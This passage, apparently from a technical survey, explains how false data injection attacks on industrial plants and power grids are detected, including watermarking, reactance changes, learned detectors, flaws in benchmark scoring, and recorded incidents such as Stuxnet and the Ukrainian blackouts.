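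The watermark's strength can change over time. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves decisions by trial and error, to adjust the watermark's variance for machine-tool controllers based on the machine's state and how well detection is working. In principle, this lets an operator use the strongest watermark only when it is most useful.

Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, try to detect false data without a watermark. They assume the attacker can falsify readings in any pattern and knows the plant's model, the readings and the detection algorithm, but does not know the controller's rule for turning readings into commands and cannot tamper with the actuators. Satchidanandan and Kumar assume the attacker knows the control rule, and keep only the watermark's random values secret.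 Their assumption is safer because a controller may use the same rule for years, while a watermark changes at every step.

The guarantees that Das and colleagues prove also do not cover an adaptive adversary. The limit on false alarms applies to a reading only if the two readings before it were genuine. The limit on missed attacks applies only if the combined effect of the false data exceeds the alarm threshold by a set margin. Das and colleagues leave stealthy attacks that stay below the threshold for later work.

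In three simulated runs with a pendulum balanced on a cart, Das and colleagues' test raised an alarm at 82 to 86% of the time steps under attack. A cumulative test with a watermark did so at 30 to 48%, with slightly more false alarms. This is weak evidence against watermarking, because the cumulative test is designed to raise its first alarm quickly, while the comparison counts every step. The simulated version of Das and colleagues' test also compares the latest residual with the average of the last 20. A constant shift in the residual cancels out after 20 steps, so the test would miss a steady drift like the one in the tank.

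### Changing the grid's electrical properties

Moving-target defence changes the system itself, so an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. In a power grid, the defender usually changes a line's reactance, which determines the voltage angle difference needed to send a given amount of power through it.

Operators can change a power line's reactance with distributed flexible AC transmission system (D-FACTS) devices, which are small and light enough to hang from the line. Operators normally use them to steer power away from congested lines. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) credits Morrow and colleagues with first proposing to use reactance changes to expose false readings.

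In the three-line loop, the flows satisfy *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃ because the lines have equal reactances. If a device adds 20% to the reactance of the first line, the rule becomes

1.2*P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃

An attacker who still relies on the old rule might add 10 MW to both *P*₁₂ and *P*₁₃. Those errors used to cancel, but now they leave a 2 MW mismatch that the ordinary residual test can look for.

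The change can also make electricity more expensive. Operators normally set reactances to minimise generation costs or power losses, so changing them for the defence tends to cost money. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) measures this cost as the increase in the cost of the best dispatch. The table below uses the earlier dispatch example, with a $20 generator at bus 1, a $50 generator at bus 3 and a limit of 60 MW on each line. It assumes the device can only add reactance.

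| Added reactance on the first line | Mismatch from the 10 MW falsification (MW) | Chance that a 95% test raises an alarm | Extra generation cost an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | $0 |
| 20% | 2 | 19% | $136 |
| 50% | 5 | 68% | $300 |

The original cost is $3,700 an hour, so the larger change adds about 8%. The change would push more power through the line that is already full, so the cheap generator has to cut its output. Under the N-1 dispatch described earlier, the change would add no cost in this loop, because the cheap generator has to stay at 69 MW whatever the reactances are. The cost in a real grid therefore depends heavily on how congested the grid is and which limits the dispatch program enforces.

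A 20% change in reactance is modest for this research. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives 20 to 50% as the typical limit on how far a device can move the reactance in either direction. If the estimator runs every minute, even a 20% change would raise the expected number of alarms from 3 to 11 an hour during an attack.

The defence can also reveal replayed readings. If the attacker records flows of 30, 20 and 50 MW before the change and replays them afterwards, they produce a mismatch of 6 MW, and each test has a 90% chance of flagging them. However, a device that failed to respond to its command would produce the same mismatch because the lines would not have changed, so the operator needs another way to confirm that the device moved.

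### Falsifications that survive the change

Some false readings fit both the old rule and the new one. If the attacker adds 10 MW to both *P*₂₃ and *P*₁₃ and leaves *P*₁₂ alone, the errors still cancel, because the lines those two readings measure have not changed. Geometrically, each rule defines a plane of possible readings, and two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share at least a straight line.

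More generally, if a linear grid model has *m* readings and *n* state variables, at least 2*n* − *m* independent falsifications fit both versions. Complete protection therefore requires at least two readings per state variable, and some grids have fewer.

Even with enough readings, this does not protect every bus. If a bus is at the end of a single line, changing that line's reactance changes the voltage angle needed to supply the bus but not the power that flows to it, so the same four matching false readings still pass the check.

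The choice of lines therefore matters. The 2025 study recommends putting the devices on a spanning tree, a set of lines that connects every bus without forming a loop. A 14-bus grid would need devices on 13 lines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (2018) assumes that only some lines have devices, which is more realistic for a large grid.

The defence also depends on keeping the new settings secret and changing them often enough. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* assumes that the operator encrypts the commands to the devices and changes the reactances before an attacker can learn the new values. An attacker who can read the true flows may notice that the old rule no longer fits, stop the attack and start learning again. Xiao and Weng's data-driven attack was already less successful with only 144 sets of past readings.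 An attacker would need more than two hours to collect that many at one set a minute, so hourly changes would make this kind of learning considerably harder.

Industrial plants can use a similar idea without changing the equipment. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes time-varying filters that transform the signals between the plant and the controller. The controller has the current filter settings and can undo the transformation, while someone who intercepts the signals sees a system whose behaviour keeps changing. An attacker who obtained the settings could also undo the transformation.

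### Silencing the sensor's own signal

Watermarking and moving-target defence work through the plant, but some attacks act directly on the sensor's surroundings. An active sensor, such as radar or an ultrasonic level gauge, sends out a signal and measures the echo, so an attacker can transmit a false echo without breaking into any computer.

Ordinary challenge-and-response authentication does not work here because the responder must calculate an answer using a secret key, and a water surface has no key. The correct echo is also not known in advance, since it is what the sensor measures, and the attacker can receive the outgoing signal too.

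PyCRA, which Shoukry and colleagues introduced in 2015, detects false signals by stopping the sensor's transmissions at random moments. A genuine echo should then disappear, so if the receiver still detects a signal above the normal background noise, something else is transmitting. The researchers demonstrated the method on magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed in cars. According to *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, PyCRA also uses a linear state-space model of the system.

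The detection delay depends on how often the sensor goes silent. If it skips 5% of its readings at random, an attacker who transmits continuously will reach the first silence after 20 readings on average. More frequent silences detect an attack sooner but leave the controller without data more often. These gaps hardly matter for a tank whose level rises half a millimetre a second, but a car at 30 metres a second travels 3 metres during a silence of a tenth of a second.

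The method fails if the attacker can detect the silence and stop transmitting before the receiver takes its next sample. A receiver that samples 1,000 times a second, for instance, can miss a false signal that ends within a millisecond. Faster sampling leaves the attacker less time but requires more expensive electronics, and a faster attacker can cancel the advantage. Researchers who later examined PyCRA disputed the claim that it is robust for this kind of sensor.

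An attacker who controls the sensor's electronics knows when the sensor stops transmitting and can report a reading that passes the test. Sensors that do not transmit, such as thermometers and most pressure gauges, have no signal to switch off.

PyCRA also does not recover the true reading after detecting a false one. A later extension estimates the missing values from earlier readings, which works for simple, short attacks but becomes unreliable as an attack continues. Long or frequent silences can then make the controller lose control of the system even though the detector has correctly identified the attack.

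## Detectors learned from data, and how they are tested

Building a learned detector takes much less knowledge of the plant than writing a conservation equation or designing a watermark. The detector finds patterns in recordings of normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings don't fit them. This approach is popular, and published detection rates often exceed 99%, but several of the usual tests also give high scores to detectors that have learned little or nothing about the process.

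### Learning normal behaviour

Most learned detectors either forecast readings or reconstruct them. A forecasting detector predicts each reading from earlier ones. The autoregressive model does this for one sensor, while a neural network can do it for many sensors at once. A reconstruction detector compresses the current readings into a shorter list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the readings from it. A neural network that does this is called an autoencoder. The list is too short to store every possible combination of readings, so training pushes the network to rely on patterns that normal readings share. It should then rebuild normal readings well and abnormal ones badly.

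In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a typical autoencoder on attack-free data from the SWaT water-treatment plant. It compresses ten successive sets of readings, taken five seconds apart, into 24 numbers, then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt readings. The researchers set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the network's errors on other attack-free data. If normal operation stays the same, the error will exceed that threshold for about 0.5% of normal readings, or about 86 sets of readings a day.

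In the three-line power loop, normal flows satisfy *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃, so two numbers are enough to rebuild all three readings. A linear autoencoder that compresses the readings to two numbers learns the plane defined by this equation, and its error is the distance from that plane, as in state estimation. It flags readings of 40, 20 and 50 MW but rebuilds 40, 20 and 60 MW perfectly. The limit that Xiao and Weng found for residual tests therefore also applies to learned detectors. A more flexible network can also learn which states are common, so it may flag a state that is possible but unusual.

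Other detectors train on labelled attacks as well as normal data. In *SoK*, a review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) point out that labelled attacks are hard to collect because the plant has to be under attack during the recording.

### Equations that guide and equations that bind

Physics-informed learning adds known equations to the training. Designers usually do this by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. For the level of a tank, the loss could be

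(prediction − reading)² + *λ* (prediction − level from the conservation equation)²

where *λ* sets how much the equation counts. Suppose the sensor in the training data reports that the level rises by 0.44 mm a second, while the equation gives 0.5 mm. With *λ* = 1, the best prediction is a rise of 0.47 mm, and with *λ* = 9 it is 0.494 mm. The penalty pulls the prediction towards the equation without ever forcing it to match. It also acts only during training, so the finished network may break the equation in conditions that the training data did not include. An attack may well create such conditions.

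Designers can also build physical knowledge into the structure of a neural network. For example, a graph neural network for a power grid can link each meter only to meters at neighbouring buses. These links limit which readings can influence a prediction, but the neural network still has to learn from data how those readings are related.

A detector's predictions are guaranteed to satisfy an equation only if the program enforces it every time. For example, a network could predict a tank's inflow and outflow, and a fixed formula could then calculate the level, so the predictions would always conserve water. False readings that conserve water could still pass, as they can with a hand-written equation.

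Nijsse and colleagues measured how many attacks explicit rules, or invariants, can catch. Their program searched normal data for rules that link pumps and valves to flows, and tank levels to metered flows, instead of relying on engineers to write them. It set the tolerance of each rule at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the errors in normal operation. An attack counted as detected if more than 1% of its readings broke a rule.

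On SWaT, five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks and nine rules detected 20. The second result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers loosened the search settings after the five rules missed the longest attack. On the WADI water-distribution testbed, seven rules detected only 3 of 14 attacks. WADI does not meter consumer demand, so the program found no reliable water balance.

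### The recordings that researchers use

Much of the research on industrial plants uses the same few sets of data.

| Data set | Source | Signals | Recording | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Working treatment plant that produces about 19 litres a minute | 51 | 7 normal days, 4 days with attacks | 36 |
| WADI | Working distribution network | 127 | 14 normal days, 2 days with attacks | 15 |
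| BATADAL | Simulated city network with 7 tanks and 11 pumps | 43 | 365 days of hourly readings | 14 |

Some attacks on SWaT and WADI run into each other, which is why Nijsse and colleagues count 35 and 14.

Research on power grids mostly uses simulations. A program calculates the flows in a standard test grid as demand changes and adds random meter errors. The researchers then falsify some of the readings. The demand may follow real records, but the researchers choose which attacks to include.

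Sensor drift in SWaT can distort the results of any learned detector. Nijsse and colleagues found that the baselines of its chemical sensors shifted by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings, so they left those sensors out. A detector that included them could flag normal readings from the attack days only because the sensors had drifted. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call SWaT flawed and unreliable and recommend that researchers stop using it as a benchmark. Researchers still used it widely in 2026, including in the digital-twin studies by Kreso and colleagues and by Kampourakis and colleagues.

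The choice of sensors can also change the result. Sarfraz and colleagues found that some studies of WADI used only a subset of the 127 signals, often without saying which or why. With 112 signals instead of 127, the score of one leading neural network rose from 0.347 to 0.571. Testing on other plants could reveal such problems, but few studies do this. The papers that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used an average of 1.3 data sets each.

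### Full credit for one detected moment

These scores are usually F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision is the share of flagged moments that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack moments that the detector flags. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. From 2018, many researchers applied a correction called point adjustment before calculating the score. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, point adjustment counts every moment of that attack as detected.

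*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) justifies this correction on the practical grounds that plant operators care whether the detector noticed an anomaly at all, not how many times the score crossed the threshold. But the correction can greatly change a result. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change in the alarms.

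Long attacks make the problem worse. Suppose each attack lasts an hour, attacks make up 12% of the data, and a program takes a reading every second. A detector that flags one second in a thousand at random has a 97% chance of flagging at least one second of each attack. Its F1 score is about 0.002 without point adjustment and 0.98 with it.

Sarfraz and colleagues found the same effect on real recordings. They compared random guessing with published neural networks and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that works like a linear autoencoder.

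| F1 score | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.783 | 0.101 |
| Best published neural network | 0.941 | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.347 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.621 | 0.501 |

With point adjustment, random guessing beats every neural network on both data sets. Without it, guessing does no better on SWaT than flagging everything.

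### Simple methods do as well

Another problem is that PCA beats all the published neural networks on the unadjusted scores. Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate each of several neural networks. On SWaT, the imitation of one leading network scored 0.808, compared with 0.810 for the original, and another imitation scored 0.800, compared with 0.799. Anything these networks had learned beyond what the linear models captured hardly helped them find the attacks in this recording.

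Earlier scores were similar. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) lists unadjusted F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.79 for two neural networks on SWaT, and 0.23 to 0.50 on WADI. Newer work has not clearly reversed the pattern, since Kreso and colleagues' 2026 linear digital twin was also competitive with neural networks.

Even an unadjusted score can mislead when one attack is much longer than the rest. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours, roughly two-thirds of all the attack time in Nijsse and colleagues' version of the data. A detector that flagged exactly that attack and missed the other 34 would have an F1 score of about 0.79. The six deep networks that Sarfraz and colleagues tested scored between 0.765 and 0.810, so we can't tell from these scores alone whether they found more than one attack. When Sarfraz and colleagues used a score that gives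 each attack equal weight, the best of the six networks got 0.425 and PCA got 0.574.

All these scores also depend on an unusually good threshold. Researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test data, but an operator has to set one before any attack happens.

### What replaced point adjustment

Researchers have proposed several replacements. PA%K counts a whole attack as detected only if the detector flags at least *K*% of it. Range-based scores measure how much of each attack the alarms cover, and affiliation scores measure how close in time the alarms are to the attack. Volume under the surface (VUS) scores combine results over many thresholds and allow for small timing errors. One version uses precision and recall, and the ROC version uses recall and the false-alarm rate.

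In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random guessing could still do well on these scores. For the main test, Lyu used 250 recordings, each with one anomaly, and counted how often a random detector reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

| Score | One random attempt | Best of 41 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 11% of recordings | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 60% |
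| VUS, precision-recall version | 2% | 8% |
| PA%K, with *K* = 20% | 1% | 7% |

All the replacements therefore work reasonably well if researchers report a single run, but affiliation and ROC scores become unreliable if they try many random starting points and report only the best result. Lyu recommends scores based on precision and recall, and asks researchers to disclose how many runs they made. The tests did not include SWaT or WADI, but the results were similar on most of the other benchmarks.

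### Attacks the detector has not met

A detector can also score well because the same attacks appear in its training and test data. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) examined this in three detectors trained on labelled attacks. They used network traffic from a small gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 messages belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories. They removed one category at a time from the training data, then tested whether the detectors could still recognise it.

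When commands that changed the controller's settings were left out of the training data, one detector's recall on those attacks fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Another detector's recall on false pump and valve commands fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when those were left out. Two of the detectors still caught almost every message with a malicious function code. Precision barely changed in any of the tests, so a researcher who looked only at precision would have missed the drop in recall.

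The detectors could recognise false pressure readings with impossible values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, without having trained on that attack. They often missed a similar attack whose values stayed mostly within the normal range. The second kind of attack matters more for physics-consistency checks, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose plausible values.

Training only on normal data avoids this fault, but Kus and colleagues note that detectors trained that way generally catch fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Such detectors can still fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

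### Have the detectors learned physics?

Researchers had already shown that attackers could evade detectors based on deep neural networks. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) examined four detectors of other kinds, all from leading security conferences. They asked whether each detector checked that readings agreed with each other, followed plausibly from earlier readings and had the usual statistical properties. They then tested the detectors with simple false readings that broke some of these conditions. An attacker could produce these readings without a model of the plant, and a person could easily have spotted them on a graph.

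| Detector | Data | Original recall | Lowest recall with false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one sensor with its own past | SWaT | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Uses rules learned from many sensors | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 |
| Autoregressive model with a cumulative test | BATADAL | 0.28 | 0 |
| Compares three sensors now and 100 steps later | Simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 0 if the attacker replays all three, otherwise at least 0.77 |

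The detector in the first row had learned which values were common but not how the process moves from one value to the next. The learned rules should have exposed disagreements between sensors, but recall fell to 0.014 when the attacker controlled only 4 of the 43. The other 39 gave little protection, although many of them measured related parts of the network.

Only the last detector was resilient, and Erba and Tippenhauer tested why. When they removed either the comparison over time or the comparison between sensors, some of the false readings reduced its recall to zero. When they retrained the complete version without any examples of attacks, it was still resilient, so the protection came from the two comparisons rather than from training on attacks. However, they tested only one such detector, with three simulated sensors, and did not try false readings designed using a copy of it.

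Recall measures how often a detector catches attacks, but not how much harm an attacker can do while undetected. A fuller test would also measure how far the attacker could push the process from normal operation, as Urbina and colleagues did.

### False data in the training set

An attacker may also be able to corrupt what a detector learns. Nijsse and colleagues studied this in federated learning, in which several plants train a shared detector by exchanging model updates instead of their data. They divided SWaT's normal data among ten simulated plants, three of which trained on data that presented certain attacks as normal. When a server simply averaged the updates, the detector's recall on those attacks fell by 11.7 percentage points. Its overall F1 score hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that score would have missed the drop.

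The researchers then used the physical rules they had found to screen each plant's training data. The attacker knew the rules and their tolerances and adjusted the data to satisfy them. These adjustments alone reduced the damage by 55%, because they also distorted the attack patterns. With nine rules, rejecting the data that still broke them increased the reduction to 78%. With five rules, screening added no significant protection.

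This is useful evidence that physical rules can make an attacker settle for a weaker effect, even if the false data pass the checks. But all ten simulated plants came from one real plant, and the rules cannot catch false data about anything the plant does not measure. The method also checks only the data that a plant submits, so a dishonest plant could submit good data for checking and train on other data.

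### Using the loops in a power grid

Learned detectors for power grids face the same difficulty. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) reported in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* that, in a simulated 300-bus grid, generated data that approximately followed the physics evaded ten learned detectors about 84% of the time on average.

The detector in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, May 2026) uses the grid's layout, which its operator normally knows but which past readings alone do not supply. In the linear model, the flows in every closed loop of lines obey a rule, such as *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₃ = *P*₁₃ in the three-line loop. A connected grid with *m* lines and *n* buses has *m* − *n* + 1 independent loops, so a 14-bus grid with 20 lines has seven.

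The detector knows which lines form each loop, but not their reactances. For each loop, it looks for the weighted sum of flows that stayed closest to zero in past readings:

minimise Σ (*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + …)², with *w*₁² + *w*₂² + … = 1

Here *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the flows on the loop's lines, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the weights, and the sum is over all past sets of readings. In the three-line loop, the best weights are 1, 1 and −1, each divided by √3. The detector applies these weights to new readings. If the weighted sum is far from zero, at least one reading in the loop is probably false. Each loop can have its own detector, which helps an operator find the affected area, and a central program combines the detectors' results.

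The layout binds this detector, because a line outside a loop cannot enter that loop's rule. The weights still come from data. Short loops need fewer weights and so give more reliable rules. If a loop has *c* lines, each meter has error variance *σ*², and the detector learned from *T* sets of past readings, the average squared mismatch on new genuine readings is approximately

*σ*² (1 + (*c* − 1) / (*T* − *c*))

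With 100 past sets, imperfect weights add about 2% to the mismatch for a three-line loop and 10% for a ten-line loop. The detector therefore uses the set of independent loops with the smallest total length.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated grids, against four kinds of false data that an attacker could produce without knowing the properties of the lines. They compared it with four other methods. The first estimates the rules from past readings without using the grid's layout. The second is an LSTM, a neural network that learns patterns over time. The third is Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector that flags readings that a few random splits of the data separate from the rest. The fourth is the grid's ordinary residual test.

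| F1 score (%) | Loop detector | Same idea without the layout | LSTM network | Isolation Forest | Residual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 44–50 | 30–32 | 34–56 | 15–17 | 28–38 |
| 30 buses | 92–96 | 57–60 | 58–60 | 14–15 | 20–50 |
| 57 buses | 98.5–99 | 72–76 | 44–56 | 16–18 | 16–19 |
| 118 buses | 99.5–100 | 94–99 | 52–56 | 16–17 | 66–75 |

The loop detector did much better than the LSTM on the three larger grids. On the smallest grid it was unreliable, and the LSTM beat it on two of the four kinds of false data. Li and colleagues suggest that larger grids are easier to protect because they have more loops to check. Knowing the layout helped most on the grids with 30 and 57 buses. On the largest grid, the version without the layout did almost as well. The loop detector also worked with the AC equations, although the difference between true and false readings was less clear.

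The comparison with the residual test is harder to interpret. In the three-line loop, the square of the loop detector's weighted sum equals the *J* that the residual test calculates. With an accurate grid model, the two methods look for much the same mismatches, so part of the gap in their scores may come from their thresholds. The residual test uses a fixed threshold, while the loop detector sets its threshold by dividing the mismatches in the data under test into a low group and a high group. That division makes sense only if some of the readings are false, so an operator would need another way to set the threshold in normal operation.

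The detector also relies on small errors in the attacker's false data. False data based on past readings usually fit the loop rules only approximately, and the detector looks for the remaining mismatch. It would miss false readings that satisfy the rules exactly. The rules also don't cover lines outside a loop, so the method offers no protection on radial distribution networks, which have no loops.

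## What recorded attacks on control systems show

The stealthy attacks described so far come mostly from theory, simulations and testbeds. Investigators reported no false readings in most published accounts of attacks on working plants and grids. The attackers usually sent harmful commands, stopped controllers or wiped devices, and staff noticed when equipment stopped working.

| Attack | Target | False readings reported? | What drew attention |
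|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Uranium enrichment plant in Iran | Yes, replayed | The malware's code |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Three electricity distributors | No | Power cuts |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Transmission substation in Kyiv | No | A power cut |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a petrochemical plant | No | An automatic shutdown |
| Lviv, 2024 | District heating | Yes, but the account is disputed | Loss of heating |
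| Poland, 2025 | Wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants | No | Lost communications, a stopped turbine |
| Britain, 2026 | Small power plant | Nothing published | A four-day shutdown |

### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Stuxnet is the clearest case of forged readings in a real plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attack routines. One changed the centrifuges' rotor speed. The other, about ten times as complex, took over the controllers of a protection system and raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Each controller handled the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges.

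According to an account on Quotables (2018), the attack code fed its 21-second loop of recorded readings to the controller's original program, the control-room screens, and any alarm software.

The original program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The program received normal pressure readings and presumably responded with normal commands, so a check comparing the two would probably have found nothing wrong. A pressure gauge that did not report through the infected controller could have exposed the attack.

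The loop was also a weakness in the attack, because real sensor noise rarely repeats exactly. Even if each reading had a one in ten chance of matching the reading from 21 seconds earlier, ten matches in a row would occur by chance only once in ten billion tries. But a sensor too coarse to register its own noise would repeat readings even without an attack.

The damage was harder to hide than the pressure, but it could be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the protection system's screens routinely showed some as isolated. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year. At 10%, almost two of 984 centrifuges would fail each week without any attack.

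Someone submitted a sample of the pressure routine to a shared antivirus service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner also cautions that outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The code therefore proves that its makers forged readings, but not how much damage this helped them do.

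### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they did this by operating the companies' own control systems. At one company they disconnected 30 substations.

The published accounts report no falsified readings. An early one, SC Magazine's *First major blackout caused by hackers likely due to malware, says SANS*, quotes a SANS director who thought the attackers could "blind system dispatchers", which would remove their readings rather than falsify them.

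The attackers did interfere with one independent source of information, the calls that customers normally make to the company when they lose power. These calls can reveal an outage even if the control room's screens do not. In one case, the attackers flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not get through. Operators eventually took the control network offline and sent engineers to run the substations by hand, which restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025).

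A second attack followed on 17 December 2016. According to the university course notes *OT Security Notes* (2026), malware called Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation, and part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour before staff restored it manually. The notes do not mention false readings. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) reports that engineers had to consider both equipment failure and another cyberattack as possible causes.

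The grid's residual test would not have exposed either attack, because accurate readings still fit the grid model after a breaker opens.

### Triton and a check on code

In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety controllers are separate from the controllers that run the process, and they shut it down when conditions become dangerous. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reported that some of the safety controllers shut the process down because a check found that the program code on their redundant processors did not match. The shutdown led the owner to investigate.

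The consistency check that exposed Triton compared copies of a program rather than checking sensor readings against physics. FireEye does not describe any falsified sensor readings in its account. An attacker who disables a safety controller may not need to falsify readings, because the danger comes from the controller's failure to act.

### Cold water reported as hot

The attack on heating in Lviv, in western Ukraine, is the closest of these cases to false data injection in its ordinary sense. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024) describes it using details from Ukraine's security service. On the night of 22 January 2024, attackers replaced the heating controllers' software with an older version that lacked the company's monitoring, so operators could no longer see what the system was doing. The attackers also made the controllers report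 inaccurate measurements. According to SecurityWeek, the controllers reported that the water was hot when it was cold. The system stopped heating it and pumped cold water to homes in sub-zero weather.

A heat balance can expose a false temperature of this kind. If *P* is the heat supplied in kilowatts and *q* is the flow in litres a second, then

residual = *P* − 4.19*q*(*T*ₒᵤₜ − *T*ᵢₙ)

where *T*ₒᵤₜ and *T*ᵢₙ are the temperatures of the water leaving and entering the heating station, in °C. Suppose 1 litre a second returns at 40 °C and the controller reports that it leaves at 70 °C. The station would have to supply about 126 kW. If the heater is off, the residual is −126 kW.

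An attacker could satisfy the equation by reporting that the water also returns at 70 °C. But that would mean the buildings were drawing no heat, which is implausible when an outdoor thermometer shows freezing weather. In Lviv, however, a check that relied on the affected controllers might have received no data.

Other accounts dispute much of this. *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident*, by Trout, a company that sells industrial security products, compares the report by Graham and colleagues with a response from SCADASEC, which cites Ukrainian sources. Graham and colleagues describe a heating company that served more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to recover. SCADASEC counts 324 affected heating units and puts full recovery at 13 hours. It also argues that the controllers mainly read heat meters and that there is no clear evidence that they controlled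 the heating.

If the devices only read meters, false values from them could mislead staff or distort bills but could not directly stop the heating. The Lviv incident is therefore moderate evidence that attackers falsified readings, and weaker evidence that the false readings caused the loss of heat. Neither account describes an attempt to make several readings agree.

### Poland and Britain

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control devices at the farms, which cut communication with the grid operators but did not stop electricity generation. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares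 the attacks to arson and describes no falsified readings.

Attackers also hit a smaller plant the same day, one that heats homes for about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how they stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water-treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Investigators again reported no false readings.

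Staff noticed the shutdown at once but wrongly attributed it to a mistake by a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks that day. A physics-consistency check would have added little, because staff could already see that the turbine had stopped.

Accurate readings can help establish what an attack did, even if no alarm was raised during it. London Loves Tech's *Russian hackers target Polish hydroelectric plant for the second time* reports that analysts examined the plant's operating data after an attack in August 2025. They found rapid spikes in turbine speed and water level, and periods of zero output, and concluded that the attackers had disrupted the plant. This evidence comes from a single press account.

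Much less is known about the British plant, which shut down for four days in July 2026. The government described it as a small-scale generator and said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Press reports blame hackers linked to Iran, but according to CPO Magazine, the government has not attributed the attack, and the authorities have not disclosed which plant it was or how the attackers got in. It is not publicly known whether false readings played a part.

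### Too costly, or not needed?

Forged readings rarely appear in these cases, perhaps because forging them takes too much effort or because attackers had easier ways to get what they wanted.

The research on grids supports the first explanation. One of the attacks on the synthetic Texas grid required control of readings at more than 800 buses, and still caused an overload only if a particular component failed. Stuxnet offers some support too, since its makers began with the complicated pressure routine and later relied on the simpler speed routine. But Langner suggests that they had become less concerned about being detected, which would also explain the change.

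The Ukrainian and Polish attacks fit the second explanation better. SANS and E-ISAC think the 2015 attackers in Ukraine could have been inside the companies' networks for six months or more. The attackers wrote custom software for substation devices and struck three companies within 30 minutes of each other, so they had skill and patience. They used both to operate the breakers directly. In Poland, the attackers spent 11 days exploring the smaller plant's network and then simply stopped its controllers.

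Whether attackers forge readings also depends on their goals. Forgery is worth the effort when the harm depends on nobody intervening. Stuxnet's makers wanted to keep damaging centrifuges for a long time, which worked only if the staff did not understand why the machines were breaking. A blackout, by contrast, is obvious to the people who lose power, whatever the control-room screen shows. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers' last step was to open the control-room interface, most likely to see what they had achieved, which required accurate readings.

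On balance, the availability of easier routes explains these cases better than the difficulty of forgery does. Attackers may therefore turn to forgery once those routes close. If difficulty were the main obstacle, they would be more likely to give up or choose another target. The Ukrainian and Polish cases cannot show which would happen, because the easier routes were open in both.

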